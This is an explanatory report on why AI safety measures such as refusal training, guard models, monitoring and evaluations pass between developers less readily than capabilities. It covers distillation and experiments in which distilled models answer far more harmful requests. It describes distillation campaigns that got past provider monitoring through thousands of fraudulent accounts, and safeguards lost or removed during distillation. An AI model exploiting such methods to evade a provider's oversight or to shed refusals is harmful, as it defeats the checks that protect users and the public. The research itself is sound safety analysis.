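# Why AI safety tools spread less readily than AI capabilities from developer to developer

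## How models, outputs, tools and documents pass between AI developers

The AI supply chain runs from the original developer of a model, through the developers who modify it, the companies that host it and the people who build applications with it, to the users. A developer is upstream of those who adapt, host or build on a model it trained or released, and they are downstream of it. Capabilities, such as skill at writing code, pass along this chain. Developers also make safety assets, which are meant to reduce the harm a model can do, such as training that leads it to decline dangerous requests or filters that screen its answers. Safety assets do not always pass along the chain with the capabilities they were made for.

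*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, including chipmakers and investors. It describes a network rather than a line, since a company can supply a partner in one deal and be supplied by it in another. The map is densest around the 36 large model providers where the search began, and it probably misses many small developers who modify models from public repositories and publish the results.

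### One path, from Claude to a code editor

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor and the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI both confirm that Composer 2 was built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. The American developer Anthropic alleges that Moonshot had been collecting answers from Anthropic's own model, Claude, to improve its systems, but did not say which Kimi model the answers went into.

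If Anthropic is right, Moonshot received text from Claude. Anthropic kept Claude's weights, the classifiers it runs over its traffic, and its power to ban accounts.

Moonshot's whole model passed to Cursor, with all 1.04 trillion parameters and the effects of any safety training Moonshot had given it. The weights do not include any screening that Moonshot applies on its own service. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial agreement. A host can screen and monitor what a model does, or leave that to its customer.

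Cursor then changed the weights, first with further training on a large body of code and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards its better attempts. On Cursor's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, ahead of 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose its starting model by comparing three open-weight models on knowledge of code, on keeping track of a file through many edits and on how well they predicted Cursor's private code. It also considered how efficiently they ran. The report gives no safety results for the candidates or the finished model, though Cursor may have run safety tests without publishing them. The report mentions safeguards only in a note to the benchmark scores, which says that OpenAI's filters refused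 eight tasks across two of its models and that Cursor scored each refusal as zero.

The last recipient, the programmer using the product, gets a service and whatever the company chooses to publish about it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reported that Cursor's launch post called Composer 2 "frontier-level" and did not mention Kimi. Until the connection to Kimi became public, a customer who wanted to read about the underlying model's limits could not have known whose documents to look for.

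*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer usually knows its direct suppliers, sometimes knows theirs, and rarely sees further up. It also shows that explanations of a model's decisions become less accurate as the chain gets longer and wider. Safety documents are a different kind of information, but they have to pass along the same chain. Information is also missing in the other direction. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, while users know what they want the model for but may never hear about the failures.

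### Distillation

Moonshot's alleged method was distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to its possible outputs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to a model over the internet do not expose the information this requires. What people now call distillation is a cruder method that trains the student on plain text from the teacher.

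The distiller begins by choosing prompts. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and usually throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student to predict the stored answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adjusting the student's weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the teacher's answer, and $q_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The sum is small when the student assigns high probability to the teacher's answers, which in practice means it has learned to write similar ones.

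*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the research and the computing power behind each answer. The distiller pays per request and can keep each answer to train on repeatedly. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this gets repeated use out of one expensive query. Lambert contrasts pay-as-you-go access to a model with a research cluster, which requires a very large commitment up front.

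Distillation takes work even when it costs little. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that a typical dataset has around a million prompts and that getting good prompts is often the hardest part. The student model then goes through a long stretch of reinforcement learning, where it has to learn largely from its own attempts. Choosing a teacher also takes work, because the strongest available model is often not the best one.

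The formula matters for safety because it sums only over prompts the distiller picked. A distiller who sends a million programming problems gets back programming answers and hardly any refusals, because such problems seldom call for one. The teacher may refuse to help with a biological weapon, but this distiller never asks it to, so the dataset contains no example of that refusal. Even if the distiller did ask, a filter for unhelpful answers might well remove the refusal.

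Developers who distill a model do not fully control what the student model learns, though. Some Chinese models tell users that they are Claude, which Lambert attributes to the student picking up recurring patterns in the teacher's text along with the skill its developer wanted. The developers presumably did not intend this. A habit of caution might also transfer unintentionally, but the description of the method is not enough to determine whether it does.

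### Five kinds of safety asset

Safety assets differ in where they reside, and that largely determines what a second developer receives without further effort.

| Safety asset | Where it resides | What a distiller receives | What someone who downloads the weights receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training: training that makes a model decline harmful requests or behave safely | In the weights | Only what shows in the collected answers | All of it, until further training alters it |
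| Guard model: a separate classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs | In separate software | Nothing | Nothing, unless the owner publishes it too |
| Monitoring: continuing review of use, with the power to block or ban | In an operator's service | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safety evaluation: a test of what harm a model can do or how well its safeguards hold | In a test set, with a scoring method | Nothing | Nothing, unless the owner publishes it |
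| Safety documentation, chiefly the model card, which states a model's uses, limits, tests and risks | In a document | Nothing, though the teacher's card may be public | Usually a card beside the weights |

Safety training is the only one of the five that comes with the weights automatically, and it is also the hardest to check. Hopkins and colleagues observe that AI components blend when developers combine them, which makes it hard to separate what each one contributed to the finished model. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller, chosen dataset) therefore has to test whether the safety training survived, because it cannot tell by inspecting the model. A developer can examine, replace or update a guard model separately from the main model, but can just as easily leave it out.

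Monitoring is the hardest safety tool to hand over because much of it can't be put in a file. For example, one prompt that Anthropic describes in its account of detecting distillation asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The request is innocent on its own but becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To detect and stop this, an operator needs records across accounts, people to interpret them and the authority to cut customers off. Some of the information can be shared, and Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other laboratories and cloud providers. But when someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no operator is monitoring its use.

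Evaluations spread easily between developers once published, but public test questions leak into training data, and a good score may then reflect memorization. Cursor's researchers give this as a reason for building their coding benchmark from private material, and safety tests face the same problem.

### Four steps of diffusion

Diffusion here means spread from one developer to others, and it has four steps. A guard model, for example, is *available* if other developers can get it on terms they can meet. A developer has *obtained* it once they hold a copy or have working access. The guard model is *in use* when it screens the traffic of a real product, and *still effective* if it keeps reducing harm there, where the product runs on a different model and users may write in another language. A common measure of this last step is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that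 a model answers, which papers often call the attack success rate.

An asset can fail at any of these steps, and evidence about one step is only weak evidence about the next. The usual mistake is to treat download counts as a direct measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, warns that automated tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers may count as a single download. It nonetheless finds that downloads follow the same trends as other measures of use. That finding is more reassuring for models, which people mostly download to run, than for safety tools, which a developer can download, try briefly and never connect to anything.

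Which step is uncertain also depends on the asset. A developer who runs a downloaded model is already using its safety training, so the only question is whether that training still works. Anyone can obtain a published test set, but developers may not run it.

### How readily capabilities spread

Capabilities spread readily through these steps. Lambert and Brand counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of the models they track by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Developers also commonly modify models. In February 2026, 69% of the new fine-tunes and adaptations Lambert and Brand recorded started from Alibaba's Qwen family.

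Distillation is harder to count, because those who do it against a provider's terms have reason to hide it. The most detailed figures from a provider are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were reasoning, tool use and coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), published in June, reported a further accusation against Alibaba, involving more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

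How much this helped the laboratories is disputed. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to matter. He estimates that the other two collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. He thinks that amount could meaningfully improve a model but is not a crucial factor in what these companies can do.

The US government went further on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy (quoted in CyberScoop), and listed the American models that each company had drawn on. They added that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld's *U.S.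 Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) rightly reads as an inference rather than a documented finding. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected K3.

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. The official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data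 and model design.

Few people in the dispute over distillation deny that a developer can pick out a skill in someone else's model and acquire a good part of it by training on the model's answers. They disagree about permission and about how large the effect is. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. American developers also use outputs from Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay from Sequoia Capital, reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its model Inkling.

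Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from these subjects. The purpose is Anthropic's guess, and the whole DeepSeek campaign was small. But if the guess is right, DeepSeek used distillation to get a restriction it wanted on its models' behaviour. Restrictions can then pass through outputs as skills do, and one reason other restrictions don't spread this way may be that no developer has sought them.

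Anthropic states in a post that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", but later says only that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It gives no test results for either claim. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and the same post argues for export controls on chips. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that online commentators were sceptical and brought up Anthropic's own record of gathering other people's work.

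Guard models and monitoring stay with the operator of the teacher model, so a model distilled from it starts without them, though its developer may supply others. That part of the statement needs no test. Whether the student model also loses the teacher's refusals does need testing, because the statement comes from an interested party. The evidence has to come from experiments that train student models and count the requests they answer.

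## Theoretical reasons to expect safety to spread more slowly

Such experiments can determine what happens to refusals under distillation, but they cannot explain why developers might adopt all kinds of safety assets more slowly than capabilities. Economics, the study of innovation and AI research offer six explanations, and several may apply to the same tool.

### Who pays and who benefits

A company can charge more for a product if it puts a better coding model into it. If the company adds a filter that stops the product from helping fraudsters, it pays for the filter, but most of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have lost money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, calls this a typical market failure, because developers don't bear all the costs their products impose on society. The report adds that companies have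 less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Scam emails are one example, since victims seldom learn which model wrote them.

Competition can add to the problem. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that gain from capable AI but risk security breaches by deploying it. A company in this model gives too little weight to a breach when outsiders bear part of the loss. Pressure from rivals may also lead it to deploy a frontier system that would not otherwise be worth the risk.

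Take a small company that runs a customer-service chatbot and is considering a guard model. All the figures in this example are invented. On financial grounds alone, the company adopts the guard model if

$$H\ell > C + Fv$$

where $H$ is the number of harmful answers the guard model prevents in a year, $\ell$ is the company's own average loss from each one, $C$ is the yearly running cost, $F$ is the number of harmless requests the guard model wrongly blocks, and $v$ is the business lost with each wrong block.

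The guard model would prevent 800 harmful answers a year, each of which would cost the company £5 in refunds and lost customers and cost other people £45. It would cost £6,000 a year to run: £3,000 for a licence, £2,000 for staff time and £1,000 for computing. It would also block 10,000 harmless requests a year, costing the company 40p each. In total, the guard model would cost the company £10,000 a year and save it £4,000, so the company declines to use it, even though it would prevent £40,000 of harm to the company and others.

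| Change (invented figures) | Loss the company avoids | Cost to the company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £4,000 | £10,000 | Declines |
| A liability rule makes the company pay £15 more per harmful answer | £16,000 | £10,000 | Adopts |
| The licence becomes free | £4,000 | £7,000 | Declines |
| The company's host supplies the guard model, switched on by default | £4,000 | £5,000 | Leaves it on |

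To change the company's decision, the law would need to make it bear only a little over £7.50 of the £45. A free licence would not change the decision, and even a guard model with no running costs would only break even, because of the wrong blocks.

With the default setting, the host pays for the licence and the staff time, but the company still loses £1,000 a year. If removing the guard model would take £3,000 of staff time, the company would need three years to earn that back, so it will probably keep the guard model. Defaults of this kind already exist. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners, notes that most closed models sold over the internet come with some built-in safety mechanisms, so the lack of standard safety tools particularly affects developers who use open models.

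### Harms that never happen

The company in the example has to guess how many harmful answers a guard model would prevent. Customers may complain about wrongly blocked requests, but nobody reports a scam that the guard model prevented. A company that has never heard of an incident might guess 200 harmful answers instead of 800. It would then decline to use a guard model even under the liability rule, because it would expect to save only £4,000.

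People who promote public health have long faced this difficulty. *Healthy Food as a New Technology*, citing the communication scholar Everett Rogers, defines a preventive innovation as an idea that people adopt now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. Rogers argued in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002) that such innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. By contrast, a programmer who switches to a better coding model can see the difference the same day.

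In *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), Rogers describes how slowly the British Navy adopted citrus juice against scurvy. In 1601, Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice every day to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but halfway through the voyage scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three. The Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795, though it readily accepted new ships and guns.

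The contrast between lemon juice and guns resembles the one between safety and capability, but it is weak evidence that lemon juice spread slowly because its benefits were invisible, since dying sailors were easy to see. Rogers points to competing remedies and to the modest reputation of James Lind, the naval doctor whose 1747 experiment also favoured citrus.

Some later evidence suggests, however, that prevention can be a selling point. *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention* (Kuperstein Blasco, 2023), a study of building materials and solar power, found that people who valued solar panels as a way to limit climate change were more likely to intend to adopt them. But people who intend to adopt solar panels may not do so, and the panels also provide electricity, whereas a guard model offers its owner no comparable extra benefit. *Recognizing the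 preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* reports only a handful of studies of prevention outside health, some of them on information security, so applying Rogers's idea to AI developers is an extrapolation.

### Tools that do not fit the next product

A guard model that is accurate in one product can be a nuisance in another. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the best-known argument for why, using the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a link to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The model writing it has no access to the web page, so it could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

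"AI safety is not a model property" concludes that safety depends largely on where and how people use a model, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside it, for example in email scanners. It allows exceptions for content harmful in any setting, such as child sexual abuse images, where one classifier can serve many products.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is not useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Their phishing example is also somewhat dated, because an AI agent that writes the email, builds the web page and sends the messages has information about the whole scheme. A careful attacker could still divide the work between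 several models.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are even partly right, a developer who copies a safety tool also copies somebody else's decisions about what to block. A filter tuned for a children's homework app would block questions about drug doses that a nurse needs answered. Suppose the guard model in the invented example came from such an app and wrongly blocked 30,000 requests instead of 10,000. The company's total cost would rise to £18,000, and the company would decline to use the model even under the liability rule. Programming skill has less of this problem because it is useful in almost any product that involves code.

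### Staff and expertise

Moving defences outside the model means somebody has to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard monitoring as a notable advantage of closed models, since reviewing an account's requests together is much easier than judging each one as it arrives. But monitoring has to continue for as long as the service runs, while a developer downloads a model only once.

A downloaded model comes without monitoring, so each new host has to build and staff its own. It may have little time to do so. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models perform about as well at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

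Even tools that a developer can download need people who understand them. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argued that a company's ability to recognise, absorb and apply outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows. Personal computers, for example, spread faster at first among people who had used larger machines. The paper also predicted that an innovation built entirely into equipment would spread faster than one that requires expertise from its users.

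Like built-in equipment, safety training stored in the weights works whether or not the developer understands it. A safety evaluation, at the other extreme, requires someone to choose a suitable test, run it properly and decide whether the score is acceptable.

Copying a capability also takes skill, and distillers find it hard to write good prompts. But companies may acquire that skill differently from the skill needed to copy safety tools. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company develops expertise close to its ordinary work as a by-product of that work, but has to invest deliberately in expertise in an unrelated field, and may not even think of doing so. Cursor's engineers can learn to judge coding models by building a code editor, but that work gives them little practice in testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

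### Tools that could help attackers

Some safety tools may never reach other developers because their owners fear that attackers would use them. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, need methods that work. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to give early warning of what criminals could do with the newest models, and say this may require better automated hacking systems. One of AISI's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Software that helps a model pass such a test might also help it carry out a real attack. Publishing a guard model carries a milder risk, since an attacker with a copy can privately try different wordings until one gets past it.

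A developer may also prefer not to build such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a developer discovers that its model is useful for hacking and has no way to prevent that use, it will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for attacks.

Security specialists have debated publishing their tools for decades, and mostly favour it. François and colleagues quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which describes a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get them anyway. The comparison with AI is imperfect. If a published tool exposes a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can issue a fix that most users will install. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but nobody can withdraw the flawed copies already on private machines.

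### Safety rules along a chain of developers

The explanations so far concern one adopter at a time, but a developer's effort also depends on what it expects the next developer to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between a regulator, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the simplest version safety is a single number, and a safer product earns more revenue. The game has five steps:

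1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The generalist and the specialist agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to safety level $\beta_0$.
4. The specialist raises it to $\beta_1$, or leaves it where it is.
5. The product goes on sale, and they divide the revenue.

Either developer can also walk away, in which case both get nothing. Their payoffs are

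$$U_G=\delta r\beta_1-c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D=(1-\delta)r\beta_1-c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here $U_G$ is the generalist's payoff and $U_D$ is the specialist's, $\delta$ is the generalist's share of the revenue, $r$ is the revenue per unit of safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the costs. Costs grow with the square of the improvement, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

If $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal 1 and the generalist and specialist divide the revenue equally, then without regulation the generalist builds to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Each earns 0.1875.

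Now the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything. Without the rule, the generalist would earn less by stopping, because the specialist would add only 0.25. With the rule, the specialist stops at 0.49 and earns almost nothing, while the generalist's payoff rises to 0.245. The product ends up slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

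With this equal division, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A minimum below 0.375 is too low for the generalist to gain by relying on it, so both developers carry on as before. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot backfire, because it requires at least the safety they would have reached without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both developers receive part of the revenue in the simple game, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. When they let the developers bargain over their shares under the 0.49 rule, the generalist ends up with about 88% of the revenue and safety is again 0.49.

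Regulating both developers works much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each developer earns 0.25, more than without regulation. They could not reach this outcome by agreement alone, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised.

A fuller version of the game includes performance as well as safety. In Laufer and colleagues' simulations where only the specialist had to meet a safety minimum, the generalist invested only in performance and left the specialist to raise safety to that minimum. The specialist therefore got capability from the generalist but had to supply the safety itself.

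Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that minimum standards never reduce total investment in safety when one provider sells access to its model to several competing companies, though very strict standards may drive companies to stop using the provider's model. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier game, where standards could backfire, to that game's simpler costs and lack of direct competition between specialists. The order of moves may matter too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so neglecting safety can lower the fee, while the generalist in the earlier game settles its share first and can then cut back on safety.

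Tsoy's results also limit the argument from private cost. In this model, competing companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because accidents cost them money. The provider may still invest too little, since its work benefits every customer and its fees recover only part of that benefit. Tsoy's example of an accident is a travel agency's chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice, and the model excludes catastrophic harm. Companies may therefore protect their own reputations well enough but still neglect harm to strangers. Neither model has been fitted to data, so they show which incentives could arise but not how strong they are.

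### Reasons to expect the opposite

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety research as close to a public good, with large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others. Companies will therefore tend to do too little of it. But once someone has paid for a safety tool and published it, every other developer can copy it at almost no cost. By this reasoning, there should be too few safety tools, but those that exist should spread quickly.

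Some safety methods have done so. The same paper discusses methods that companies have refined extensively and still rely on in frontier systems, and there it cites Constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from an AI that follows written principles. But training on feedback can also make a model more helpful to customers, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it.

François and colleagues argue that openness improves safety because outsiders can inspect a system, correct it and adapt it to their own language and culture. Openness would ease the problem of context, since a developer could retune a borrowed filter instead of accepting someone else's decisions. Several participants in their meeting work for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. François and colleagues nonetheless acknowledge obstacles, including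 duplicated tools that do not work together and a shortage of safety tests in languages other than English.

How much free copying would save depends on whether copying or using a tool costs more. In the invented example, the licence was £3,000 of the £10,000 total, so free copying would save only £3,000.

### Predictions

All six explanations predict low adoption, so a low adoption rate cannot show which of them is right. Comparing adoption between tools or between developers is more informative.

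| Explanation | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Private cost, shared benefit | Companies adopt tools that protect themselves sooner than tools that protect outsiders | Equal adoption of both at similar cost |
| Low visibility | Adoption rises after a publicised incident, even if the risk has not changed | No rise after such incidents |
| Continuing cost | Small developers download tools but seldom run monitoring | Small developers monitor use as often as large ones |
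| Context | Tools become less accurate in a new product or language | Accuracy holds without retuning |
| Dual use | Owners withhold or restrict the tools most useful to attackers | Owners publish these as freely as other tools |
| Skill | Developers with safety expertise use more of the tools available to them | Expertise makes no difference |
| Opposing case: cheap copying | Free published tools soon enter wide use | Many downloads, but few products that use the tools |

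## Experiments on what ordinary distillation does to safety behaviour

Most developers who distil a model want to transfer a skill, such as reasoning or programming, and give little thought to refusals. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 along with six smaller models distilled from it. The company released a seventh in May.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

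DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The last stage of its training included a reward for safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on the model, DeepSeek labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and trained a separate model on them to score new responses. The scores covered R1's reasoning as well as its final answers, and DeepSeek used them as a reward in reinforcement learning for only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

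The students had no such stage. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) notes that DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the students and documented no safety training for them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, traces a set of roughly 800,000 samples to an intermediate version of R1, before the stage with the safety reward. If DeepSeek reused that set for the students, as the matching size suggests, the students learned from a teacher only partly trained for safety.

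Some of the teacher's refusal habits seem to have reached the students anyway. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from one student's reasoning about a harmful request and had two students continue from them. Both usually refused when the opening described the request as coming from someone else, but almost always complied after two openings that treated it as the model's own puzzle. One student started from Llama and the other from Qwen, so the pattern may come from their shared teacher, though Yamaguchi and colleagues offer that only as a possible explanation.

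### How much safety the students lost

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a study from the Chinese company Huawei, tested 32 open-weight models on five public sets of harmful requests and compared R1's students with their starting models. In one adversarial condition, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a harmful-answer rate of 7.9% and its student had a rate of 58.6%. (The number before the B gives a model's size in billions of parameters.)

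The students built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted this kind of attack better than their starting models. On one test set, the rate under a stronger version of the attack was 16.1% for Qwen3-8B and 9.0% for its student. In a different adversarial condition, their rates were almost the same, at 36.5% and 37.3%. Li and colleagues still conclude that simple distillation generally degrades safety.

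Li and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the loss of safety. They count a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the final answer is harmful, so a student that writes something dangerous while reasoning and then refuses still fails. A starting model that answers directly is judged only on its answer. The scoring cannot explain the whole difference, however, because they also report a loss of safety when the students skip the long reasoning.

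The starting models are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues say that DeepSeek built some students on models without instruction training, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests and usually to refuse some of them. Such a model has few refusals for distillation to remove, so a student that answers harmful requests may never have learned to refuse them.

Sources disagree about which students this applies to. Li and colleagues list the versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B without instruction training as starting models, whereas *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists instruction-trained versions for all six original students. It also gives Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the starting model for the largest student. If that is correct, the 7.9% is the figure for a close relative of the starting model.

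Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models and scored the results out of 100, with higher being better. On tests of handling harmful content safely, Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.6 and its R1 student scored 73.4, so the average failure rate rose from about 3% to about 27%. The student was no more willing than Llama to answer harmless requests. The doubt about starting models applies here too, because Yamaguchi and colleagues list this student's starting model as Llama-3.1-8B, without the word "Instruct".

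In *aiXamine*, the "adversarial robustness" score for the same pair fell from 56.9 to 2.6. This score measures performance on ordinary language tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, with the wording altered to mislead the model. It doesn't measure refusals. Guessing would normally earn far more than 2.6 on such tasks, which suggests that the student often failed to give a usable answer. Deniz and colleagues cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and a reasoning model can use those up before it reaches its answer. But the student built on Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 under the same limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain the fall.

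Deniz and colleagues have a different explanation. R1's students trained only on the teacher's text and never received corrections on their own attempts. Deniz and colleagues argue that this pushes a student to put nearly all its probability on the teacher's exact words, so a small change in the prompt can then produce a very different answer.

To check this, the researchers compared the internal activations of students with those of their starting models on 50 altered prompts. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were 0.09 and 0.07 for R1's students built on Llama and Qwen. For students made by another method, which Deniz and colleagues say does include such corrections, the averages were 0.83 and 0.53.

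These figures show that R1 distillation changed the models a great deal, but not that overconfidence caused the collapse. Over many sampled answers, the standard distillation loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so a student would become overconfident only if it memorised individual answers. It is also hard to explain why the student built on Qwen3-8B learned from R1 without collapsing.

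### Losing refusals to harmless data

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) avoided the confusion over starting models by using three small instruction-trained students and measuring each one's refusals before distillation. The training data was a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Each student learned partly from those answers and partly from the output probabilities of a larger teacher in the same family.

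The experiment varied the prompt template, the format that wraps each request. A chat template adds special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and a plain format omits them. The safety tests then used the chat template for every student model, as a real product would.

| Student | Test set | Harmful-answer rate before distillation | After distillation in plain format | After distillation with chat template |
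|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat template led to more harmful answers in every row, though it also made the students better at following ordinary instructions. Much of the loss of safety did not depend on having a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the same data with the chat template but no teacher, it answered 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than the distilled version. Qwen's results were also similar with and without a teacher. On HarmBench, however, two of the students did worse with a teacher. Llama answered 39.8% of the requests with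 a teacher and 22.5% without one, and Gemma answered 19.6% with a teacher and 13.3% without one.

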